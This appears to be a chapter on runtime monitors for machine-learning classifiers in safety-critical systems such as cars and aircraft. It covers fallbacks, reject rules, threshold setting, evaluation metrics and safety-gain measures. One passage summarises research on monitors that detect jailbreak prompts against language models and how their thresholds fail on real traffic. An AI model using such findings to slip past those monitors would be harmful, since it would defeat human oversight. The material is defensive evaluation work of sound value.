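The mildest reaction is to record the alarm and act on the output anyway. This needs only storage and someone to examine the records, and a false alarm does almost no harm, but recording gives no protection on the current drive. It can help improve the model later. Ferreira and colleagues report that companies commonly store large numbers of images during operation, then label them and use them to retrain the model. A monitor can help pick out the useful images, but engineers should add a random sample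 because the alarms leave out every error that the monitor missed. Recording also lets engineers count a new monitor's false alarms before they give it any control.

A warning leaves the decision to a person, who must be alert, know what to do and have time to do it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A warning sounded in the cockpit, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. People also learn to ignore warnings when most of them are false.

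### Withholding or replacing the output

Withholding the output works if the rest of the system can manage without it for a while. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, note that a car's traffic-sign classifier can occasionally reject an uncertain reading, as long as a correct one arrives early enough for the car to brake or steer.

The system needs a separate signal for a rejected output, so that it isn't handled as a harmless one. If a pedestrian detector's rejected output reaches the planning software as an empty list, the car will treat the road as clear. In this case, a rejection signal would probably trigger emergency braking.

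A default value has to be acceptable whatever the right answer is, and such values are hard to find. Even a low default such as 30 km/h can be dangerous, because a car that slows to 30 on a motorway may cause a collision. The last accepted limit is a better substitute between signs, but a poor one where the limit changes, as in the village example. Engineers can reduce this risk by letting the stored value expire after a certain time or distance.

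Sometimes a vaguer answer is enough. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a system could report "vehicle" when it can't distinguish a car from a truck. This works if the planning software would treat both the same way. It doesn't help with a sign that could be 30 or 50, because "speed limit" alone doesn't specify how fast the car should drive.

### Getting a second answer

The system can also try to repair the input and run the model again. Software can remove haze from an image or fill in damaged pixels, and a backup camera can replace a faulty one. These methods take extra time, and they work only if the system has identified the cause of the problem. They cannot help with a class that was missing from the training data, which the classifier would get wrong even from a perfect picture, or with a familiar object in an unusual state, such as an overturned truck.

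The system can also switch to a different model. A stronger model may be too slow or expensive to run on every image but practical for the few that set off an alarm. A simpler model may be less capable but easier to verify. Either can fail on the same inputs as the original model.

The system can hand over to a person, who can often read the sign directly. A handover needs more time than a warning because the person has to understand the situation and take control. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can itself be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction.

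### Undoing the action or stopping

To undo an action and retry, the system needs a saved state, a way to recognise failure and a second attempt that differs from the first. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives an example from sorting. A fast, unverified program can rearrange the items in a list, but a protective component prevents it from adding, changing or deleting any. If the result is out of order or late, a slow, verified program sorts the items again.

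The retry works because the first attempt could not destroy anything and the second uses a different method. Running the same classifier on the same image would normally repeat the mistake. Many actions also have effects that cannot be undone, such as a car collision, though a software agent may be able to recover a file it changed.

Stopping requires a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. Khokhar and colleagues contrast trains, which can usually stop, with aircraft, which cannot stop in flight. A drone can land only if it finds a clear place. Emergency braking may be unsafe for a car on a motorway. Even a safe stop ends the service the system provides.

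### Classifiers that can reject their own answers

A fail-controlled classifier is a classifier with added checks, so that it gives a right answer, a wrong answer or a rejection. The aim is to turn wrong answers into rejections, which engineers can prepare for. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues proposed the idea in 2024, in an earlier paper also called *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*. The 2025 paper describes nine designs, five of which check a single classifier:

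- A self-checking classifier computes a trust score as part of its normal work.
- A watchdog timer rejects answers that arrive unusually early or late.
- An input processor looks for problems in the input, such as signs that it is out-of-distribution.
- An output processor examines the answer, usually by requiring a minimum confidence.
- A safety wrapper combines evidence from the input, the output and, where possible, the internal values.

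The other four designs combine several of these classifiers. Recovery blocks try them in sequence until one gives an answer that passes its check. Voting runs them in parallel and rejects the answer unless enough of them agree, while weighted voting gives some votes more influence. Stacking trains another classifier to turn their outputs into a final answer.

To score a design, let ε be the share of inputs that the original classifier gets wrong. The checks reject some of these errors, φ_m, and let the others through, ε_w. They also reject some right answers, φ_c:

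ε = φ_m + ε_w

φ = φ_m + φ_c

Here φ is the total share of answers rejected. The overall recall of the rejections is φ_m/ε, and their overall precision is φ_m/φ.

Khokhar and colleagues tested input processors on records of machine faults, network attacks and software errors. Some kinds of fault, attack and error appeared only in the test data. The check in these results used Extra Trees, which combines many decision trees. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all inputs.

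| Classifier and data | Errors before | Errors after | Answers rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, machine faults | 12.6% | about 0% | 12.6% | 99.5% |
| Decision tree, software errors | 6.3% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 63.6% |
| Decision tree, network attacks | 12.3% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 44.1% |
| Naive Bayes, network attacks | 26.9% | 25.3% | 22.2% | 7.0% |

The result for machine faults is almost ideal. Unfamiliar faults made up about 12% of that test set, close to the classifier's overall error rate, so the unfamiliar inputs were probably almost the same as the inputs it misclassified. On network attacks, more than half of the rejected outputs were correct.

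The same check helped naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, much less. The check rejected 22.2% of inputs for both classifiers because it does not consider their answers, but naive Bayes made most of its errors on inputs the check accepted. Rejecting the same share at random would have removed about 6 percentage points of error, while the check removed only 1.6.

How often a confidence check rejects answers also depends on the classifier. When Zoppi and colleagues required 80% confidence from logistic regression, another simple method, its errors on network attacks fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, but the check rejected 62% of its answers. In the 2025 tests, the same requirement never rejected an answer from the decision tree, whose confidence was always 100%.

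Image classifiers showed a similar trade-off. Averaged over three image collections, an input check on a DenseNet rejected 3.2% of answers and left 18.1% wrong. A confidence check rejected 32.7% and left 5.1% wrong.

### The SPROUT safety wrapper

SPROUT, a safety wrapper that works with any classifier, combines several measures of uncertainty. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine kinds, including the classifier's confidence, its answers to similar inputs and its agreement with other classifiers. A separate model learns from earlier data sets which combinations of these measures indicate an error, and developers can reuse that model on a new task.

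SPROUT's best result was on a network-attack data set, where logistic regression made errors on 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the answers, and none of the remaining answers were wrong. On photographs of food, it reduced the errors of AlexNet, an older image classifier, from 16.69% to 3.28%. It helped little on pictures of flowers and facial expressions. Classification with SPROUT also took four to five times as long, which may be too slow for a car.

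On tabular data, SPROUT relies mainly on measures that compare the classifier's answer with those of other classifiers. These measures accounted for about 87% of the total importance in the combined model. One of the other classifiers is XGBoost, which is usually much stronger than logistic regression. A developer should therefore test whether XGBoost alone would answer the rejected inputs correctly, because using its answers could be better than rejecting the inputs.

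### Comparing the fallback with the rejected answers

Whether rejecting an output helps depends on the fallback, which is what the system does instead. If the fallback also gives an answer, and all errors are equally harmful, rejection helps only when the fallback is wrong less often than the classifier on the rejected inputs.

In the network-attack test with the decision tree, the check rejected 222 of every 1,000 answers, of which about 98 were wrong, and missed about 26 other errors. A fallback that is wrong on 30% of the rejected inputs would add about 67 errors, for a total of 93, compared with 123 without the monitor. One that is wrong on 60% would add 133, for a total of 159, so the system would do better without the monitor. For naive Bayes, the fallback would have to be wrong on less than 7% of the rejected inputs to reduce the total number of errors.

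A fallback's average error rate is a poor guide to how well it will do when the alarm sounds, because inputs that are hard for one model are often hard for another. In the 2025 tests by Khokhar and colleagues, a decision tree was wrong on 10.4% of inputs, and logistic regression with a confidence check gave wrong answers on 8.4%. If these errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong on about 1% of inputs, but both were wrong on 6%.

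Adding a final fallback can also hide a problem. One set of recovery blocks rejected 73% of unfamiliar network attacks, 48% of unfamiliar software errors and 98% of unfamiliar machine faults. After the researchers added a decision tree that never rejects, all three figures fell to zero because the system answered every unfamiliar input, whether or not the tree could handle it.

Stacking rejected none of these inputs either, yet it reached nearly perfect accuracy on machine faults. It had learned that a rejection by the earlier classifiers usually meant a fault, so it could output "fault". That works when there are only two possible outputs, but ruling out one speed limit still leaves several others.

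### Handing control to a simpler system

The Simplex architecture builds a trusted fallback into the system. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks whether its commands are safe. If a command is unsafe, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. They invited audience members to insert bugs into the control software, and the bugs could not make the control worse.

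The monitor in Sha's 2008 paper often cannot determine whether a command is correct, so it predicts the state that the command would lead to. It rejects the command if the machine might become unstable and otherwise lets it through, even if a better command exists. Simplex therefore tolerates harmless errors that a monitor that checks only for correctness would reject.

The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle, which limits what the aircraft may do even when nothing is wrong. Engineers also have to show that faults in the normal controller's software cannot corrupt the secondary controller, and that the secondary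 controller will always run in time.

Aviation engineers call the wider approach runtime assurance. ASTM's current standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents it as an alternative to proving during design that a complex function is safe. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) of NASA describe Simplex as an emerging way to allow machine learning in aircraft. NASA guidance by Brat and Pai, written to inform the US aviation regulator, makes separate recommendations for the monitor and the backup function, so a good monitor does not remove the need for evidence about the backup.

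Perception systems often have no such backup. The 1995 design relies on the controllers being able to measure the machine's state, as a flight controller does with instruments for speed and altitude. But a car's image classifier is the source of information about signs and pedestrians. If it is the only source for the speed limit, rejecting its output leaves a simple controller without a limit to follow.

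Other sensors solve part of the problem. A laser can detect an obstacle without machine learning, but it cannot reliably distinguish a pedestrian from another vehicle. In Ferreira and colleagues' example, a car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A car that stopped for every obstacle would be of little use in traffic. Systems that depend on vision therefore often fall back on a human driver or emergency braking, despite the risks of both.

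### Requiring several alarms in a row

A car's camera takes many pictures of the same sign, so the system does not have to react drastically to a single alarm. Khokhar and colleagues explain that railway systems already treat a component as faulty when it sends no information for many cycles in a row, and repeated rejections can likewise lead to a safe stop.

Suppose a monitor checks ten images per second. As in the earlier example, it raises an alarm on 10% of ordinary images and 80% of images with a real problem. The car brakes only after two alarms in a row. If the images were independent, two ordinary images in a row would both set off an alarm 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

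Requiring two alarms in a row also delays the reaction to real problems. If each image has an 80% chance of raising an alarm, the first alarm comes after 1.25 images on average, and the first two in a row after (1 + 0.8)/0.8², or about 2.8 images. In the extra 0.16 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels a little over four metres.

A false alarm on one image makes a false alarm on the next more likely, because the cause, such as low sun, will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Suppose 10% of ordinary images set off an alarm, and a false alarm has a 70% chance of being followed by another on the next image. The chance that two ordinary images in a row both set off an alarm is then 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. If the images were independent, it would be 1%, so requiring two alarms in a row is far less effective than that calculation suggests.

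Missed problems also tend to repeat from one image to the next. The correlated column below uses the same overall alarm rates but assumes that an alarm on a real problem has a 95% chance of being followed by another on the next image, and a miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another miss.

| | Independent images | Correlated images |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm on a given image | 10% | 10% |
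| False alarms on two given images in a row | 1% | 7% |
| Real problem missed over five images, one alarm required | 0.03% | 8.2% |
| Real problem missed over five images, two in a row required | 5.8% | 13.3% |

Engineers should therefore measure these rates on recorded drives instead of multiplying the rates for single images. Spacing the checks further apart makes them less alike but lengthens the delay.

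A less strict rule requires two alarms among the last three images. If the images are independent, this raises the chance of catching a problem within three images from 77% to 90%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.8%.

The car can withhold the suspect reading at the first alarm and brake or hand over control only after repeated alarms. Engineers still have to add up the whole delay, including the time the fallback needs to take over. In a version of Simplex with three computers, Sha and colleagues guaranteed a switch within twice the longest sampling period after a violation became detectable. At ten samples per second, that could add another 0.2 seconds.

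### Returning to normal operation

If the car returns to normal as soon as the alarm stops, it may keep switching back and forth. The monitor in the example misses 20% of images with a real problem, so if the misses are independent, the first one comes on the fifth image on average. The car would then start using the classifier again after half a second, with the problem still present.

Requiring three quiet images in a row extends the average time before such a mistaken return to about 155 images, or 15 seconds. Once the problem has gone, the system returns after about 3.7 images on average, or 0.4 seconds. The rule works because quiet images are much more common when nothing is wrong. Correlation weakens this rule too. With the repeated misses assumed above, the average time before a mistaken return falls to about 3.4 seconds.

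The car also needs evidence that the classifier has recovered, so it should keep running the classifier without using its answers. Sha and colleagues introduced new control software in a similar way. The new program received live data while the system monitored its output, and it took control only after that output had settled. Waiting also reduced the risk of a sudden jump when the program took over.

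The rule for returning to the classifier should also depend on what caused the alarm. Fog can clear without any repair, so an automatic return may be reasonable. After a camera failure, a short run of normal images may mean that the fault is intermittent, so it is safer to keep using the fallback until someone inspects the camera.

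## Setting the alarm threshold from costs

The alarm threshold is the monitor's suspicion score at which the system starts rejecting outputs. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong output is, how bad a rejection is, and how often the fallback is wrong.

### The rule for a single output

Suppose an output is wrong with probability p and a wrong output costs L, in money, delay or any other unit. Accepting the output then costs pL on average. Rejecting it costs c, for instance in extra computing or a person's time. The fallback is wrong with probability q, and its errors also cost L, so rejecting costs c + qL on average. Rejecting is cheaper when

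pL > c + qL, or p > q + c/L.

If the fallback is perfect, q is zero and the rule becomes p > c/L. This is the classical reject rule from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Its usual form rejects an answer when the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − c/L. The rule suits a machine that passes unclear characters to a clerk who always reads them correctly.

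Most fallbacks are not that good. Suppose L is 100 and c is 5. If the fallback is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If it is wrong 30% of the time, the threshold is 0.35. Accepting an output that has a 25% chance of being wrong carries an expected loss of 25. Rejecting it carries an expected loss of 15 with the better fallback and 35 with the worse one, so a system with the better fallback should act on the alarm and a system with the worse one should ignore it.

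When a monitor gives only an alarm, with no probability, p is the share of alarms that fall on wrong outputs. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues trained a second network to recognise images on which a classifier does badly, including its confident mistakes. On 10,000 pictures of clothing, the monitor rejected 37% of the outputs, which reduced the error rate from 12.0% on all the pictures to 3.3% on the rest. About 27% of the rejected outputs were wrong. At the costs above, rejecting them is worthwhile with the 10% fallback but not with the 30% one.

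The rule depends on the fallback's error rate on the rejected inputs, which is often higher than its average. It also assumes that all errors cost the same, but in the earlier village example, the fallback's limit of 100 was more dangerous than the classifier's misreading of 60. When the costs differ, the system should reject if p times the cost of the model's error exceeds c plus q times the cost of the fallback's error.

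### Finding the threshold from labelled outputs

A developer doesn't need exact probabilities to apply the rule. It is enough to sort labelled outputs by the monitor's score and count the errors at each level. Here is an invented set of 1,000 outputs:

| Suspicion score | Outputs | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Medium | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| High | 100 | 25 | 25% |
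| Very high | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The next table gives the total cost of each policy, again with L = 100 and c = 5. Coverage is the share of outputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those it accepts.

| Scores rejected | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost, fallback wrong 10% | Cost, fallback wrong 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.7% | 7,700 | 7,700 |
| Very high | 95% | 4.9% | 5,450 | 6,450 |
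| High and above | 85% | 2.6% | 4,450 | 7,450 |
| Medium and above | 70% | 1.0% | 5,200 | 11,200 |

The lowest-cost policy rejects both high and very high scores when the better fallback is used, but only very high scores when the worse one is used. These results agree with the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.35, respectively.

The right threshold depends on the error rate of the outputs nearest to it, not the average over all rejected outputs. If the system rejects everything from medium upwards, 70 of the 300 rejected outputs (23%) are wrong. This is above 0.15, so the alarm as a whole looks worthwhile with the better fallback. But only 10% of the medium group are wrong, so accepting that group would save 750.

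### Coverage and selective risk

Letting a model answer only when it seems reliable is called selective prediction, or selective classification. As the threshold becomes stricter, coverage falls and selective risk usually does too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and each row of the table above is a point on such a curve.

The curve leaves out what happens to the rejected outputs. The lowest selective risk in the table, 1.0%, comes with the highest cost if the fallback is poor. A fixed risk target leaves this out too. A team that wanted at most 5% errors among accepted outputs could meet that target by rejecting only the outputs with very high scores. With the better fallback, it would then accept 100 outputs at an average cost of 25 each, although rejecting them would cost 15 each.

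A risk target is still useful when a regulator or customer sets one, but a low error rate on a small labelled set may be luck. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) therefore calculated an upper confidence limit on selective risk for every candidate threshold, and chose the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose limit stayed below the target. With a 5% target and 1,000 labelled images, a score based on the spread of the classifier's probabilities accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the classifier was wrong on 2.05% of those. With 250 labelled images, a score based on distance between internal values could not meet the standard at any threshold.

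Such guarantees need a lot of data. To have 95% confidence that one threshold keeps the error rate below 5%, a developer needs 59 accepted images with no errors. Gogulapati's test covered 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once, which raises the number to 171. The guarantee holds only while new images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

### Averaging over every threshold

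Researchers who compare monitors often don't know the costs in any particular system, so they summarise the whole risk-coverage curve in one number. The most common is the area under the curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If the most confident answer is wrong and the next two are right, selective risk is 100% when the system accepts one answer, 50% when it accepts two and 33% when it accepts three, so a single error raises a long stretch of the curve. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the weight of an error as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs with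 lower confidence. An error made with more confidence than 99.9% of outputs has a weight of 6.9, ten times that of an error at the median.

Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. It replaces selective risk with the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of outputs, including rejected ones. A confident error then adds the same small amount at every level of coverage that includes it, so it counts only about twice as much as an error in the middle of the confidence ranking.

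The two measures can disagree. In an invented example, two classifiers each give 20 answers, ranked from most to least confident. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one.

| | Positions of the wrong answers | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1, 19, 20 | 0.667 | 0.188 | 0.058 |
| Classifier B | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 0.625 | 0.108 | 0.085 |

Classifier A makes fewer errors and ranks them better, yet AURC favours B. AUGRC favours A, and it always improves when either accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. On a large test set,

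AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½(1 − accuracy)².

In a comparison of 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six data sets. On CIFAR-10, AURC scored a method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking as better, because it heavily penalized the other method for a few confident errors. The images in those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the data set.

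AUGRC isn't the right measure for every purpose. If a system acts only on its most confident 10% of answers, errors among those answers matter a great deal. For such cases, Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area under only the relevant part of the curve.

AURC and AUGRC don't reflect differences in the cost of errors unless the tester includes those costs in the error score. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, even though one makes costlier errors. The proof also covers any measure that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, including AUGRC in its usual form.

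A monitor with a good average score can also perform poorly at the threshold in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model give answers it would normally refuse. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of attacks against Llama-2. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 5.4% of harmless prompts, it caught only 11% of those attacks. It caught all of them at a slightly lower threshold, which raised the false alarm rate to 7.6%.

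### Thresholds for unknown threats

To set a threshold from labelled outputs, a developer needs examples of what will go wrong, but a monitor is supposed to handle problems that nobody foresaw. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* examined how much this matters. It combined the three image collections and two network designs from the perfect-detector experiment by Guérin and colleagues with four monitoring methods to make 24 monitors. It tested each one against nine threats, again three each of new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks.

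For every monitor and threat, the researchers tuned the threshold on four sets of images: familiar images alone, familiar images with that threat, familiar images with the eight other threats, and all of these together. They then tested it on separate familiar images and examples of that threat, scoring each alarm by whether the classifier was wrong.

They first chose thresholds that maximised F1, which balances precision and recall. In 116 of 864 trials, this produced a monitor that rejected everything. To fix this, they tried repeating examples of the rarer outcome until right and wrong answers were roughly balanced. They also tried maximising the g-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of right answers accepted.

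Knowing the threat in advance gave the best thresholds. Adding a pool of other threats did not make up for lacking that knowledge, and with the g-mean it gave worse results than familiar images alone. The study therefore recommends familiar images and the g-mean when the developer does not know what threats to expect. Both remedies also beat the common default of accepting 95% of right answers on the balanced measures, although the default rejected fewer right answers.

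The study's detailed example is a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance, facing one kind of adversarial attack. Its AUROC was 0.848 throughout, and only the images used to tune the threshold changed. These are the results with the g-mean:

| Images used for tuning | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 90.9% | 68.1% |
| Familiar and the actual attack | 87.9% | 71.3% |
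| Familiar and eight other threats | 61.3% | 84.3% |

About a quarter of the answers in this test were wrong. With L = 100, c = 5 and the 10% fallback, the threshold tuned on familiar images would cost about 9,300 per 1,000 images, and the threshold tuned on the eight other threats would cost about 13,700. The tuning procedure set the second threshold too high because the other threats had spread the scores of right answers so widely.

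In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) later tried to imitate unknown threats with data the developer already has. They retrained a classifier several times, leaving out different classes, and treated the missing classes as unfamiliar. This helped most with detectors that have several adjustable settings. For a detector with seven settings, it gave a better AUROC than tuning on random noise or adversarial images in 10 of 12 tests on small photographs. The method improves the detector's score, but the developer still has to choose the alarm threshold.

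*Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) uses a similar idea to set the threshold itself. It withholds each known type of network attack in turn, finds the best threshold for detecting that type as unknown, and averages these thresholds. This should work well if future attacks differ from known ones about as much as the known ones differ from each other, but a developer cannot verify that beforehand.

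Operators can also keep adjusting the threshold while the system runs. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), people label every flagged input and a small random sample of the accepted ones. The sample shows how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses, and the system moves the threshold to keep that number low. *ASAT* (2025) extends the method by also updating the score. Its guarantee assumes that the kind of unfamiliar input stays the same, so it can fail when a new kind appears, until the system detects the change and starts again.

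### How thresholds go wrong

The cost rule treats p as a true probability, but many scores are not calibrated, meaning they don't match the real frequency of errors. Suppose a classifier reports 95% confidence on a group of answers, but 20% of them are wrong. The system would accept them at a cost of 20 each, when rejecting them and using the 10% fallback would cost 15. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

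A developer can check calibration by counting the errors among labelled outputs with estimates close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.15 and the estimates are calibrated, about 15 in 100 of these outputs should be wrong. Chance can shift that count by about seven in either direction, so a few hundred outputs are better. Recalibration can correct the estimates, but even an accurate probability of failure does not show whether intervening would help.

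A threshold can also become wrong because the share of bad outputs changes. If a share π of all outputs is wrong, and the alarm catches a share r of those and a share f of the right ones, then the chance that an alarm marks a wrong output is

p = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

With the rates from the earlier confusion table (r = 0.8 and f = 0.1) and a threshold of 0.15, acting on an alarm is worthwhile only while more than about 2.2% of the classifier's outputs are wrong. If the classifier improves and its error rate falls below that level, acting on the same monitor's alarms does more harm than good.

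Checking p requires labeling a random sample of all outputs, including accepted ones, at regular intervals and recalculating p from it. Counting alarms is not enough because, without labels, a harmless change in ordinary inputs can look exactly like an increase in bad ones, as Balachandran (2026) proves in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

People often set a threshold without stating the costs, but every threshold implies some. When recall and the share of right answers accepted are about equal, maximising the g-mean means rejecting any output that is more likely to be wrong than the average one. For a classifier with an 8% error rate, that includes outputs with a 9% chance of being wrong. The fallback is wrong 10% of the time, so rejecting these outputs makes no sense even if a rejection is free.

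A team can work out the c/L its threshold implies by measuring how often outputs just above the threshold are wrong and how often the fallback is wrong on the same inputs. If the figures are 8% and 5%, c/L is 0.03, so the team is treating one wrong output as equal to about 33 rejections. The people responsible for the system can then say whether they agree. It also helps to try other values of L. With the fallback that is wrong 30% of the time, doubling L moves the threshold only from 0.35 to 0.325, so measuring the fallback's error rate matters more here than settling the exact value of L.

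Finally, a monitor can meet its false-alarm target in validation and miss it in use, as a robot's failure monitor also did. Tehabsim and colleagues set jailbreak monitors to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, one monitor flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The real prompts tended to score higher, partly because prompts from the curated collection were also used to build the monitor. Similarly, Balachandran found that detectors calibrated on training data had a false-alarm rate of 19.4% against a target of 10%.

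Too little validation data can have the same effect. Some intrusion detectors use the highest score in a period without attacks as their threshold. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) notes that a new harmless event then has a 1 in N + 1 chance of setting off an alarm, where N is the number of events in that period. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on the amount of data rather than on the developer's choice. When one detector was given a smaller sample of its validation day, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

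To check whether a monitor meets its false-alarm target, a team can run it on live inputs without letting it act, then label a random sample of outputs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 400 correct outputs should produce about 20 alarms, and 40 would be strong evidence that the rate is too high. When Tehabsim and colleagues raised the threshold for Llama-2 to suit real prompts, false alarms fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, but the average share of attacks the monitor caught also fell, from 97% to 57%. A team that changes its threshold this way has to compare the costs again, because a threshold that meets the false-alarm target may no longer have the lowest cost.

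## Measuring safety gained, hazard left and service lost

The cost rule for thresholds requires a number for how bad each wrong output and each rejection is. In a moving vehicle, both numbers depend on what happens next. In 2022, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues proposed comparing a system's safety with and without its monitor. They split the comparison into three measures. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful service lost because of the monitor.

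### Two returns and three formulas

The tester first scores the consequences of each output with two numbers. The safety return, R^S, measures how safe the system is after acting on the output. The mission return, R^M, measures how much of its job the system gets done. The word "return" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the sum of the rewards a system collects from a given moment onwards.

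Take n test inputs, a model f, a monitor m and an imaginary model f* that is always right. The three measures are

SG = (1/n) Σ [R^S(f with m) − R^S(f)]

RH = (1/n) Σ [R^S(f*) − R^S(f with m)]

AC = (1/n) Σ [R^M(f) − R^M(f with m)]

When the first two are added, the term for the monitored system cancels:

SG + RH = (1/n) Σ [R^S(f*) − R^S(f)]

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model, so their sum must be the same for every monitor tested on the same model and inputs. Readers can use this to quickly check published results. Safety gain can also be negative, which means the residual hazard is larger than the hazard without a monitor.

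The returns can weight some errors more than others. Suppose a sign reader makes 50 errors on 1,000 signs. In 40 of them it reads a 30 limit as 20, and in the other 10 it reads a stop sign as a speed limit. The tester sets the safety return at 0.9 for the mild error, 0 for the serious one and 1 for everything else, including any rejection. The unmonitored hazard is then (40 × 0.1 + 10 × 1)/1,000, or 0.014.

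One monitor catches 36 mild errors and 2 serious ones, which gives it a recall of 76% and a safety gain of 0.0056. Another catches 10 mild errors and 9 serious ones, which gives it a recall of 38% and a safety gain of 0.010. The second monitor removes nearly twice as much hazard despite its lower recall.

### When every error counts the same

Many testers have labelled images but no information about consequences. They can set the safety return to 0 when the system accepts a wrong answer and the mission return to 0 when it rejects a right one. Each return is 1 otherwise. The three measures are then the shares of all images with a wrong answer rejected, a wrong answer accepted and a right answer rejected.

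If e is the model's error rate, SG/e is the monitor's recall, RH/e is its false-negative rate and AC/(1 − e) is its false-positive rate. The perfect out-of-distribution detector in the earlier 1,000-image example has a safety gain of 0.10, a residual hazard of 0.04 and an availability cost of 0.10.

Availability cost defined this way leaves out part of the lost service. That detector rejected 200 images, but the measure counts only the 100 that the classifier got right, because a wrong answer was of no use to the mission. A driver who has to take over 200 times would probably count all 200. The total share of images rejected is SG + AC.

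### Two classification monitors

The 2022 paper applied the measures to three systems and scored each in two ways. The simplest system was a small network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 79% accuracy. The test set included photographs with altered brightness. Two monitors checked for unusual images, one using the classifier's internal values and the other using those of an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild images. The researchers set both monitors to reject 30% of the training images.

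When the monitors were tested on catching the classifier's errors, the auto-encoder monitor had a safety gain of 0.184, a residual hazard of 0.140 and an availability cost of 0.304. The corresponding figures for the monitor based on the classifier were 0.074, 0.251 and 0.154. For each monitor, safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the classifier's error rate, and the two sums agree to within rounding, at about 32%.

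The second monitor did no better than rejecting images at random. It rejected 22.8% of all images, and rejecting that share at random would have produced the same safety gain (0.074) and availability cost (0.154). The auto-encoder monitor did somewhat better than chance, rejecting 57% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones.

The researchers also scored both monitors on detecting altered brightness, and the auto-encoder again had a much higher safety gain. In this test, as in others of detection alone, neither return depends on the classifier's answer.

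### A braking car in simulation

The second system was a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. A network detected pedestrians in the camera image, and the car braked if one was in a critical area ahead. The monitor raised an alarm if the image had too little contrast or if a detected object appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. Any alarm stopped the car. The researchers ran 53 simulations of a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, with different image faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise.

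They scored the results frame by frame, where any missed or imaginary object was an error, and then by what happened to the car.

| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |

The last column, SG/(SG + RH), makes the two rows easier to compare because their unmonitored hazards differ (0.247 and 0.150). The monitor does well on the frame-level scores, with few false alarms, but on the other scores it prevented half of the accidents and took away 80% of the driving.

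The accident figures are based on very few events. With 53 runs, a hazard of 0.15 corresponds to 8 accidents. The monitor prevented 4 of them, so its true success rate could be anywhere between about 16% and 84%.

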